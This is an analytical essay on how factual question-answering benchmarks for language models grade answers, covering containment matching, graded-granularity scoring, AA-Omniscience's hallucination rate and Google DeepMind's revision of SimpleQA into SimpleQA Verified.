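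The paper's example of a false acceptance is not clear-cut. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT answered "Jack Nicholson" and added many details. The researchers counted this as wrong because he won in 1976, but the award was for a film released in 1975, and people often label Oscars by the year of the film.

Graders have improved since then, at least in following the gold answer. GPT-4 sometimes ignored it. For example, it rejected "Jermaine Jackson" as the singer who performed "Somebody's Watching Me" with Michael Jackson, although that name was among the gold answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness by replacing gold answers with wrong ones and checking whether graders still marked responses against them. With random replacements on PopQA, a benchmark of questions about mostly obscure subjects, GPT-4o's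 accuracy as a grader fell from 98.0% to 70.9%, while GPT-5's fell only from 99.7% to 99.3%.

At least one newer method still has difficulty with false additions. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) divides answers into eight classes, including right answers with true additions and right answers with false ones. Its automatic measure checks whether the response and the gold answer imply each other. The measure separates exact answers from wrong ones 98% of the time, but it does less well with additions, which the gold answer rarely covers. Given one answer with true additions and one with false additions, it scores the one with true additions higher about 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

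### Containment matching

Containment matching is an easy way to grade long responses. It accepts any response that includes a gold answer as a string. If the gold answer is "1995", it correctly accepts "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", which exact match would reject. It also accepts some wrong answers, such as "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the gold answer is Edward Hopper (Tran, 2026, *Not One Belief*). Unless it is limited to whole words, it also finds "Oman" in "Roman". *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) therefore uses whole-word matching as its main lenient measure.

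Containment made scores on Natural Questions much too low, although examples like these suggest it makes them too high. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, had people grade answers to 3,020 of the benchmark's questions and compared the results with containment for four language-model systems. The systems scored 14.5 to 17 points lower under containment than under human grading. GPT-4 scored 61.8% under containment and 78.8% under human grading.

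The reported figures are enough to calculate both kinds of error. Containment and human grading gave different results on 17.5% of GPT-4's answers, and containment's score was 17.0 points too low. False rejections and false acceptances add up to 17.5% of the answers and differ by 17.0 points, so false rejections were 17.25% and false acceptances 0.25%. The same calculation for the other three systems gives false rejections of 15% to 17% and false acceptances of 0.2% to 2.3%. Containment requires the benchmark's wording somewhere in the response, so "B. R. Ambedkar" still fails.

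Errors of this size reversed one ranking. FiD, an older retrieval system, scored 59.2% by exact match and ChatGPT-3.5 scored 57.9% by containment, but human graders gave FiD 68.9% and ChatGPT-3.5 73.0%. Scoring both by containment would not have corrected the ranking, because containment accepts every answer that exact match accepts, so FiD's score could not have fallen. On TriviaQA, which has long alias lists, the automatic scores were only 7 to 8 points too low, and human grading left all five systems in the same order. *CUS-QA* (2025) also found that simple string measures ranked systems much as people did on text questions, probably because many of the answers were names.

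Containment had one advantage in 2023, on the long answers from Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, where it agreed with people 82.3% of the time, compared with 69.5% for GPT-3.5 as a grader.

### Containment on PopQA and in recent evaluations

PopQA has used containment from the start. Mallen, Asai and colleagues built its 14,000 questions from Wikidata statements about, for example, a film's director or a person's occupation (*When Not to Trust Language Models*, 2022). For each question they accept every value that Wikidata lists and mark a response correct if any part of it exactly matches one of them.

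*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) still grades PopQA by checking whether the gold answer appears anywhere in the output. The paper calls this measure "Exact Match", so a reader could easily compare its results with scores from much stricter grading. KARLA trains a language model to query the YAGO database while it writes, and software inserts the result into the text. On 1,399 questions about little-read subjects, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 23.4% on its own and 80.9% with KARLA.

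Here too, grading probably rejects right answers at unequal rates. YAGO and PopQA both take most of their content from Wikidata, so KARLA inserts names in much the same form as the gold answers. The plain model has to produce an accepted wording by itself. If containment accepted 90% of KARLA's right answers but only 60% of the plain model's, the true scores would be about 90% and 39%. The gap would shrink only from 57 points to 51, so KARLA's advantage is too large to be an artefact of grading.

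In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked whether their grading rule affected their results. They compared an untrained Llama model with two trained versions of it on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, and accepted a response if it contained a gold answer or was contained in one. Dropping the second condition lowered the untrained model's average from 37.7% to 36.2% and their own version's from 46.0% to 45.7%. The three models also stayed in the same order when a prompted grader scored 300 of the questions. These checks support that comparison, but the grading rule might matter more for models that phrase their answers differently, since these three began as the same model and may well phrase theirs alike.

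Other evaluations from 2026 use prompted graders. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of short factual questions, prompts its grader to accept any response that conveys the gold answer and doesn't contradict it, even if the response also includes incorrect details. This is a form of containment that doesn't depend on exact wording.

Some researchers tried a prompted grader and returned to string matching. Tran had planned to use one alongside containment, but it failed a validation test whose threshold he had set in advance, so containment remained the main measure. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), a study of how language models retrieve stored information, reports no model-graded accuracy. Its grader marked between 11% and 65% of abstentions as correct, depending on the retrieval method. When it graded the same 50 responses twenty times, the scores ranged from 30% to 38%. The study reports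 token F1 and exact match, and adds containment because some gold answers begin with a preposition that correct responses leave out.

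## Vague answers, partly right answers and refusals

Even a grader that recognizes every name and phrasing needs a rule for responses that are true but less precise than the gold answer, such as "1958" when the gold answer is a full date. Most benchmarks either reject such a response or give it full credit. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes a scoring method between the two. The method, GRANOLA (short for "granularity of labels"), replaces the single gold answer with a list of true answers ordered from fine to coarse.

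### From one gold answer to an ordered list

Yona and colleagues started from EntityQuestions, a benchmark that turns Wikidata facts into questions with templates such as "Where was [X] born?" For each question, they looked up short Wikidata descriptions of the entities in the question and answer. A language model, PaLM 2-L, then used the descriptions to write coarser versions of the answer. For Fiona Lewis's birthplace, the answers are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". The dataset has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each.

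The lookup searched by name, so it sometimes found the wrong entity. About 30% of the names matched more than one Wikidata item, and the software took the item with the lowest identifier. For "Who is the author of Hollywood?", it picked the neighbourhood in Los Angeles. Yona and colleagues used a language model to flag descriptions that didn't fit the question, and removed 1,409 examples as a result. They then checked 358 of the remaining answers by hand and found all of them true, though some were uninformative or out of order.

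To score a response, the grader finds the finest level i at which the response matches a listed answer. A match means that their token F1 exceeds a threshold. Accuracy is 1 if the response matches at any level and 0 if it matches at none. Informativeness gives less credit for coarser matches:

informativeness = exp(−λ(i − 1)),

or 0 if there is no match. The constant λ sets how quickly the credit falls. The table scores five possible responses about Fiona Lewis, with λ set to 0.5 for illustration. Standard accuracy uses only the finest answer.

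| Response | Standard accuracy | GRANOLA accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westcliff-on-Sea | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Essex | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| England | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| London | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colchester, Essex | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |

The last row shows a flaw in the matching rule. Colchester is the wrong town, but the response also contains the word "Essex", so its token F1 with "Essex" is 0.67. That score must be above the threshold, because Yona and colleagues' examples of accepted answers include "London" for "London Borough of Sutton", which has a token F1 of 0.40. A model that names the wrong town and adds the right county therefore gets as much credit as one that gives only the county.

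A grader that measures similarity in meaning can't replace the list. BLEURT, a trained similarity measure, scored true but vague answers almost as low as wrong ones. When PaLM 2-L's responses were compared with the most specific gold answer, the average score was 0.83 for exact answers, 0.28 for true but less specific ones and 0.26 for wrong ones.

### How much measured knowledge rose

People tend to give vaguer answers when they are less sure. To make a model do the same, Yona and colleagues designed a procedure called decoding with response aggregation (DRAG). It samples several responses to a question and asks a language model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them. When they asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born, its responses included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. All three dates are wrong, because he was born on December 1, but they agree on the year, so DRAG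 should answer "1958".

They tested two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and scored each method's responses by both standard and GRANOLA accuracy:

| Method | What the model does | Gain from accepting coarser answers |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Always picks the most likely next token | about 5 points |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | Answers or declines | about 5 points |
| Prompt that asks for a suitable level of detail | Fits its answer to its uncertainty | nearly 20 points |
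| DRAG | Combines several sampled responses | nearly 20 points |

The gain for greedy decoding comes from the scoring rule alone. PaLM 2-L's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 55.1% when coarser gold answers also counted, and the other 44.9% of its responses were wrong at every level. Most of its errors under the stricter rule were therefore false statements rather than correct but less specific answers.

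The 20-point gain is the difference between DRAG's scores under two scoring rules, not its improvement over greedy decoding. For the smaller model, PaLM 2-M, greedy decoding gave 45% exact answers, 5% true but less specific ones and 50% wrong ones. DRAG gave roughly 37% exact, 20% less specific and 36% wrong, and declined the remaining 7%. Counting every question, including those DRAG declined, GRANOLA accuracy rose by 7 points, from 50% to 57%. The gap between DRAG's two scores is so large partly because DRAG gave fewer exact answers than greedy decoding, which lowered its standard accuracy by about 8 points.

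Yona and colleagues exclude abstentions when they calculate accuracy, which puts DRAG at about 61%. They also found that DRAG was more informative than greedy decoding, but this depends on λ, which sets how much coarser answers count. DRAG gains 15 points of coarser answers and loses 8 points of exact ones. If every coarser match is at the second level, DRAG scores higher only if a second-level answer is worth more than about half an exact one.

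### Whether a coarse answer shows knowledge

Coarse answers are easier to guess. A model that knows nothing about a person with a Russian-sounding name can guess that the person was born in Russia, and it will often be right. Yona and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that lucky guesses are a problem for all question answering, that a benchmark might also need to ask for reasoning or evidence, and that how to treat such guesses depends on how one defines knowledge. This describes the problem fairly but leaves open how much of the gain came from guessing.

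The GRANOLA paper's strongest evidence for real knowledge comes from questions about obscure subjects. Under standard accuracy, DRAG's score fell steeply as the question's subject became less popular (measured by Wikipedia page views), while under GRANOLA accuracy it levelled off. The paper concludes that models have coarse knowledge even of very rare entities. But guessing from names would produce the same pattern, because an obscure person's name is as good a clue to their nationality as a famous person's. DRAG would also turn such guesses into correct answers. If a model sees a German name and proposes Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, DRAG aggregates them into "Germany". One way to separate the two explanations would be to ask the model about invented people with similar names and see how often it gives the same country.

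Yona and colleagues tried to exclude answers that anyone could give from the question's wording alone, such as "a writer" for the author of a book. They told PaLM 2-L to stop before it reached such answers, and removed others with a fixed list. A few remained, including "a music label" as the answer to which music label represents a singer. Their answers for the author of *The Adding Machine* also include "a playwright", which adds little for anyone who knows that it is a play.

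Two newer papers are relevant to the objection. *Granuscore* (2026), which measures how coarse a text is without needing a gold answer, found that models were right more often on benchmarks with coarser gold answers. This is consistent with coarse questions being easier, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) trains models to choose their level of detail and compares their answers with generic ones such as "an author". This comparison can detect empty answers, but not a country guessed from a name. The paper ranks correct fine-grained answers highest, followed by correct coarse answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

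### Incomplete lists

An answer can also be incomplete when a question has several right answers and the model gives only some of them. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) uses the example of the teams Lionel Messi has played for. Earlier work often marked a partial list as entirely wrong or avoided such questions. The paper instead splits the response into items and calculates precision, recall and F1 over whole items rather than words.

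Suppose the gold answer lists four teams Messi played for and the model names only two of them. A strict grader that requires the full list gives 0. The item-based score is an F1 of 0.67, because precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. PopQA's rule, which accepts a response containing any one of the stored values, gives 1. If the model adds a team Messi never played for, the item-based score falls to 0.57 but the other two scores stay the same, so they can't distinguish an incomplete answer from one that is also partly false.

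The item-based score is the most informative of the three, but using it assumes that the correct answer is a complete list. For example, someone who asks for a team Messi has played for needs only one.

### AA-Omniscience and its four grades

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, gives vague answers their own grade in its benchmark of factual knowledge, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system using GPT-5 wrote the questions from published sources. The company instructs each model to give only the answer and tells it that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly.

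A prompted grader, at first Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the gold answer is 24.8. The response "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted responses, the three reported figures are:

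accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A partially correct answer has the same effect as an abstention in all three formulas. It adds nothing to accuracy or the index, and it lowers the hallucination rate because it increases the total without increasing the number of incorrect answers. GRANOLA, by contrast, would give the answer "25" partial credit.

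Guessing raises a model's expected score on the index only if the guess has a better than even chance of being right. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest halving the penalty for a wrong answer, which would lower the required chance to one in three.

The line between partial and incorrect answers is less clear than the formulas suggest. The grader's instructions define a partial answer as accurate and nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail. Yet one worked example marks "1.5" as incorrect for version 1.5.0 of a software library, although the explanation calls the answer "correct but incomplete" (a separate rule requires version numbers to match exactly). The instructions also treat extra precision inconsistently. If the gold answer for a company's profit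 is 28 million dollars, "28.1 million" is only partially correct, but if the gold answer for its earnings is 100 million, "100.2 million" is correct. The instructions are more lenient than SimpleQA's on hedged answers. For example, a statement of ignorance followed by two names, one of them right, counts as not attempted.

### Three hallucination rates from the same responses

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 (high) and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. These rates cover only the 61% of questions that each model didn't answer correctly, so GPT-5 gave incorrect answers to 0.81 × 61% = 49% of all questions and Grok 4 to 39%.

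The published index supports this calculation. Grok 4 was one of three models with an index above zero, which is consistent with 39% of its answers being correct and just under 39% being incorrect. If 64% of all its answers had been incorrect, its index would have been −25.

The share of questions each model attempted is harder to work out because Jackson and colleagues don't report how many responses were partially correct. Responses counted as neither correct nor wrong make up 12% of the total for GPT-5 and 22% for Grok 4, and they could be partial answers or abstentions. If all of GPT-5's were abstentions, it attempted 88% of the questions and got 56% of those wrong. If all were partial answers, it attempted every question and got 49% wrong.

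| Share of responses that were incorrect | GPT-5 (high) | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Among questions not answered correctly (published rate) | 81% | 64% |
| Among all questions | 49% | 39% |
| Among attempted questions | 49% to 56% | 39% to 50% |

The gap between the models is 17 points using the published total and 10 points using all questions. If the leftover responses were all abstentions, the gap among attempted questions is 6 points.

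The published rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't produce the right one, which is useful for studying whether the model recognizes the limits of its knowledge. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the share of attempted questions that the model gets wrong, and the published rate can badly mislead them. A model that answers 100 questions and gets 99 right has a hallucination rate of 100%, because its only failure was a wrong answer. A model that gets one right and nine wrong and declines the other 90 has a rate of 9%, although nine in ten of its answers are false.

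Even people who use the hallucination rate define it differently. The launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), defines it as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers and abstentions, leaving out partial answers. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines it as incorrect answers divided by all answers, but then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These add up to more than 100%, which is impossible under that definition. Under the launch article's definition, the model was wrong on about 40% of all questions, which matches its reported index of 13.

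### Moving partial answers to another category

Suppose that 5% of each model's responses were partially correct. This number is invented, since the real one is unpublished, but it shows what the grade does to the results:

| Treatment of partial answers | GPT-5 hallucination rate | Grok 4 hallucination rate | GPT-5 index | Grok 4 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate grade, as published | 81% | 64% | −10 | 0 |
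| Abstention | 81% | 64% | −10 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 89% | 72% | −15 | −5 |
| Correct | 88% | 70% | −5 | 5 |
| Left out altogether | 88% | 70% | −11 | 0 |

Counting vague answers as correct raises the hallucination rate by almost as much as counting them as incorrect. The rate is the share of incorrect answers among questions the model did not answer correctly, so counting vague answers as correct shrinks that group without changing the number of incorrect answers. More lenient grading would therefore make both models appear to know more and hallucinate more.

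The order of GPT-5 and Grok 4 on hallucination rate is fairly secure. Counting partial answers as incorrect would push Grok 4's rate above GPT-5's only if partial answers made up at least 10 percentage points more of Grok 4's responses than of GPT-5's. The order at the top of the index was less secure. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 and Grok 4 scored just above zero, so a difference of about five percentage points in their shares of partial answers could have reversed them under a different rule.

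### Results in late 2026

Scores have risen much since the launch. According to Artificial Analysis, by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had both the highest index (43) and the highest accuracy (65%) on the original version of the benchmark. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small is unlikely to know many answers to expert questions, so it presumably declined nearly all of them.

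In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) also replaced the model that grades AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna and changed the graders of two other benchmarks. Most models' scores on the company's Intelligence Index moved by less than a point, but the index averages several benchmarks, so the effect on AA-Omniscience alone could have been larger.

Version 1.1 followed in October. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised any that were ambiguous or had errors, so the scores are not comparable with earlier ones. On the company's current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index (now called the net score) at 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68%.

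The other rates follow from these figures. Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's published hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, while Carbon is much better at declining questions it can't answer correctly. Carbon's error rate is lower by 58 points as a share of the questions each model didn't answer correctly, which is the published measure, and by 17 points as a share of all questions.

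This choice also affects the Intelligence Index, where one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. That component puts Carbon about 2.9 points ahead of Fable 5.1. If it used the share of all questions instead, the lead would be about 0.9 points.

### Right answers with false details

A partly right answer can also be precise but contain something false. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models on 827 Arabic questions, many of them written to mislead, and had people label the responses. If the main answer is right but the model adds an incorrect or unsupported detail, the labeller marks the response "no hallucination" but records the detail as a partial hallucination. An abstention also counts as no hallucination, and a wrong answer given with clear hesitation counts as an error but not a hallucination.

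The rates are high partly because of how Alansari and Luqman chose the questions. They first tried 1,153 questions on the same 17 models and dropped those on which two or fewer models hallucinated, which left 327. They then wrote 500 more that targeted the weaknesses they had seen. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Average words per answer | Factual hallucinations | Partial hallucinations |
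|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.9 | 25.2% | 1% |
| Claude Opus | 24.6 | 33.0% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 21.7 | 35.8% | 3% |
| Qwen3 80B | 9.5 | 61.4% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 13.9 | 65.4% | 4% |
| GPT-o3 | 5.2 | 80.1% | 0% |

The paper gives the values in the last column, such as 0.01 and 0.03, as percentages and describes most rates as below 0.05%. These values must be fractions, because one response out of 827 is 0.12%.

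Counting partial hallucinations as hallucinations would add at most about four points to any model's rate here and leave the seven best models in the same order. But the prompt asked for brief answers without extra details, so the effect could be larger when models write at their usual length.

Alansari and Luqman found that models with longer answers tended to have more partial hallucinations, and suggested that extra words create more chances for unsupported details. Their figures for all 17 models give a correlation of about 0.7 between answer length and the rate of partial hallucinations. Grok 4 and Qwen3 80B don't fit the pattern well, since their answers are much shorter than Claude Opus's but their rates are as high or higher.

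A response can contain a partial hallucination only if its main answer is acceptable. About a third of Grok 4's responses met that condition, compared with two thirds of Claude Opus's. If the published rates are shares of all 827 responses, false details appeared in about 12% of Grok 4's otherwise acceptable answers, 8% of Qwen3 80B's and between 4% and 5% of Claude Opus's. By this measure, Claude Opus added false details less often than the other two models, even though its answers were much longer. A better test of the effect of length would have the same model answer the same questions briefly and at length.

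## SimpleQA and its revision, SimpleQA Verified

A benchmark can avoid many disputes over vague or partly right answers by asking only questions that have one short, indisputable answer. OpenAI built SimpleQA this way in 2024, and Google DeepMind published a revised version, SimpleQA Verified, less than a year later. Google's researchers reported one model's score after each main step of the revision, so readers can estimate how much of the change in its score came from new grading rules and how much from a different selection of questions.

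### How OpenAI wrote the questions

The people who wrote SimpleQA's questions, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, supplied an answer for each question and a link to a page that supported it. The trainer then read responses from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. All four models were versions of GPT-4 for most of the work. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 so that some questions would be easy enough to tell small models apart.

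A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if a prompted language model judged that the two answers matched, the second trainer agreed that the question had a single answer that would not change over time, and the trainers' links came from at least two websites. This left 4,326 questions. Links from two websites may be weak evidence, because Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions and other sites often copy from it.

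Questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4 might be easy for other companies' models, so Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 38.2%. They took these scores as a sign that the benchmark was hard for models in general. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 1%. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude answered 44.5% correctly and GPT-4o 38.0%. Claude may have declined the hardest questions, or choosing questions that were hard for GPT-4 may have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage.

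### Where the 3% error estimate comes from

To check the finished benchmark, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The grader marked 56 of these answers wrong, and Wei and colleagues read all of them to find out why.

| Cause of the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected a right answer | 15 |
| The third trainer answered incompletely, for example with only the year when the question asked for month and year | 7 |
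| The third trainer contradicted the source they cited | 6 |
| The question or its gold answer had a real fault | 28 |

Half of the mismatches were therefore mistakes by the grader or the third trainer, as OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) also reports. The other half, 28 in 1,000, gives the estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be between about 2% and 4%.

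A question can be faulty even when its gold answer is not wrong. One question asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and two reputable websites gave different dates. A third asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at an exhibition in Vancouver, but it was shown there in both 2014 and 2015. A model can still give the gold answer to questions like these, so the faults probably lower most models' scores by less than three points.

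The estimate could also be too low. Wei and colleagues assumed that the grader accepted no wrong answers, and they did not report reading the 944 answers it accepted. The third trainer also searched the same web as the first two. If all three relied on the same incorrect page, their answers would agree and the check would miss the error.

### Why hard questions are more often faulty

Selecting questions that models get wrong raises the share of questions with wrong gold answers. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks difficult. As with measured errors, the effect grows as models improve. If 3% of the questions are faulty, and the filter models are marked wrong on all the faulty questions but only 10% of the sound ones, 24% of the questions that pass the filter are faulty. This is the worst case, since models sometimes reproduce a wrong gold answer.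 A human check after the filter can remove many of the faulty questions, and OpenAI had a second trainer do one.

### Google DeepMind's revision, step by step

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduces SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to 1,000 and tracks how the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, changed as the set shrank. The paper calls this score F1, but it is OpenAI's F-score, not the word-overlap measure of the same name.

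| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro F1 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 | |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 | selection |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 | selection |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 | selection |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 | selection |
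| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 | selection |
| Resolve source conflicts, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 | selection and answers |
| Resolve source conflicts, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 | selection |
| Add acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 | answers |
| Remove questions that every filter model solved | 1,000 | 55.6 | selection |

The first five steps dealt with repetition and imbalance. For example, 119 of SimpleQA's questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of all answers were dates. When Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. These steps removed 72% of the questions but changed the score by only about a point.

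Haas and colleagues then used several models with web search, along with the original source pages, to look for conflicting evidence. They removed non-numeric questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources gave different answers, and corrected the gold answer where they could. They also removed numeric questions whose sources did not agree with the gold answer to within 5%. The two steps together raised F1 from 54.0 to 56.5.

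It's hard to say how much of this 2.5-point rise came from corrected answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted almost every question, so its F1 is close to its accuracy and gives an approximate count of right answers. The non-numeric step removed 101 questions, and Gemini's right answers fell by 31, from about 658 to 627. If no correction changed a grade, Gemini had been right on 31% of the removed questions, compared with 54% of the whole set before the step. Removing questions could therefore account for the entire rise. If corrected answers also raised the score, Gemini must have done better than 31% on the removed questions.

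Only the step that added numeric ranges kept the same questions, so its 1.9-point gain, or about 20 questions, most clearly shows the effect of changing labels. The final step lowered the score by 2.8 points by discarding 73 questions that all three filter models had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 71 right answers, nearly one for each discarded question, so the drop comes from the selection and not from stricter grading.

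Gemini scores only half a point higher on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA. The conflict and range steps added 4.4 points, and the other steps took away 3.9.

### How close a number has to be

One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 54 United Nations missions, agencies, funds and programmes in 2019. The gold answer is 8,282. The original grader rejected a response of 8,333 under OpenAI's last-significant-figure rule, although it was only 0.6% too high. Haas and colleagues added a range of 8,199 to 8,365 to the gold answer, which made the response correct.

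They sorted 201 numeric answers into four classes:

| Class | Typical use | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Counts up to 50, identifiers, mathematical constants | 89 |
| About 1% either way | Quantities from 51 to 10,000, such as lengths, votes or medium-sized populations | 84 |
| About 5% either way | Quantities above 10,000, such as national budgets or large populations | 12 |
| Excluded | Codes, and values that are clearly errors | 16 |

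A margin therefore applied to 96 answers. If the rest of the grading stayed the same, about one in five of these changed from wrong to right for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Under these classes, the allowed error jumps at 10,000, from 99 for a gold answer of 9,900 to 505 for one of 10,100. The published examples don't always follow the classes. The length of a 105-kilometre cycle race has a range of 103 to 107, which is nearly 2% either way. In the grader's instructions, a citation count of 120,000 has a range of 118,000 to 122,000, although the 5% class would allow 114,000 to 126,000. This range is stricter than OpenAI's rule, which accepted 115,000 and 124,000. The new instructions fix the inconsistent height example in OpenAI's prompt by setting the limits at 1.72 and 1.74 metres.

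Accepting a range of answers is reasonable when sources round or count differently, but harder to defend when a question asks for an exact figure. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The gold answer is 2,111,578, and the original grader rejected a response that was 46 visitors too low. That seems too strict, but the new range accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so a model could get credit for a good estimate without having learned the figure.

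### Extra information, hedging and refusals

Haas and colleagues also looked for responses that the original grader judged inconsistently, by having it grade each response ten times with a high level of randomness. After reading the responses whose grades varied the most, they made three changes to the grader's instructions.

Extra information no longer affects the grade unless it contradicts the gold answer. In one example, the question is who governed Assam from February to May 1949, and the response correctly names Sri Prakasa but says he served until May 1950. The new grader should ignore the May 1950 date. This makes grades more consistent, but the benchmark can't detect the false details that Alansari and Luqman counted as partial hallucinations.

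A response may now name several candidates if it settles on one, and the grader judges only that one. In the invented example of the painter Liisa Varnik, who died in Tallinn, "Probably Tallinn, possibly Tartu" was incorrect under OpenAI's rules and is now correct. "Either Tallinn or Tartu" changes from incorrect to not attempted. Haas and colleagues wanted listing guesses to bring no benefit. A list without a final choice still earns no credit, but it lowers the F-score less than before, because an incorrect response counts twice as much as an unattempted one in the score's denominator.

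The third change added more examples of refusals, such as a statement that the model can't find any information on the subject. The original grader had been inconsistent on a response that said the television series *Severance* never gives the number of years a character worked in his department (the gold answer is 7). This response is hard to classify because it declines to give a number but also makes a false claim about the show. The new instructions still mark as incorrect a flat denial, such as a claim that Barack Obama has no children.

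### How many SimpleQA questions are faulty

The conflict stage removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%. This share is not comparable with OpenAI's estimate of 3%, because Haas and colleagues had already selected the questions for difficulty. Their filter favoured questions that three models had missed, so it would have tended to keep faulty ones.

Counting questions instead of comparing shares suggests that difficulty filtering is not the whole explanation. If 4% of the original benchmark was faulty, the top of the plausible range, it had 173 faulty questions. The step that removed questions because of their source sites cut the set by 30% regardless of difficulty, so about 120 of the faulty questions should have remained. That is fewer than 145, even if the earlier filters removed none of them. Either OpenAI's check missed many faults or Haas and colleagues applied a stricter standard, or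 probably both. OpenAI counted a conflict only if it led a third person to a different answer, while Haas and colleagues searched for conflicts with several models at once.

The revision also left at least one error in place. One of the six sample questions that Haas and colleagues print asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. The gold answer is 33.7738, with an accepted range from 33.7586 to 33.8022, but this is the city's longitude. Its latitude is about 14 degrees south, so a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. This one example doesn't show how common such errors are.

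### Which models' scores changed

Haas and colleagues compared 13 models on the original and revised benchmarks, using the same grader model for both. The average score hardly changed, but four models' scores, marked with an asterisk, changed by a statistically significant amount. The original scores were calculated from the revised scores and the published differences.

| Model | SimpleQA F1 | SimpleQA Verified F1 | Change |
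|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 55.6 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 52.3 | +1.8 |
| o3 | 50.0 | 51.9 | +1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 | −3.5* |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 | −4.0* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 | −4.4* |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 | +2.9* |

Question selection most likely explains the three declines. GPT-4o was one of the models used to filter questions by difficulty, so the procedure favoured questions that it had missed. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 are successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another filter model, and may well have many of the same knowledge gaps. The other ten models gained 0.75 points on average. The two smaller Gemini 2.5 models fit this explanation less well, since they are successors to the third filter model but lost only 1.4 and 0.4 points.

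Correcting labels would not normally lower a score by four points. It could if a model had often reproduced wrong gold answers, but there is no obvious reason why these three models would have done that more than the rest. Label changes may have contributed indirectly. The two Claude models probably gained less than other models from the wider numeric ranges because they declined about two thirds of the questions, so they had a smaller gain to offset the harder selection of questions.

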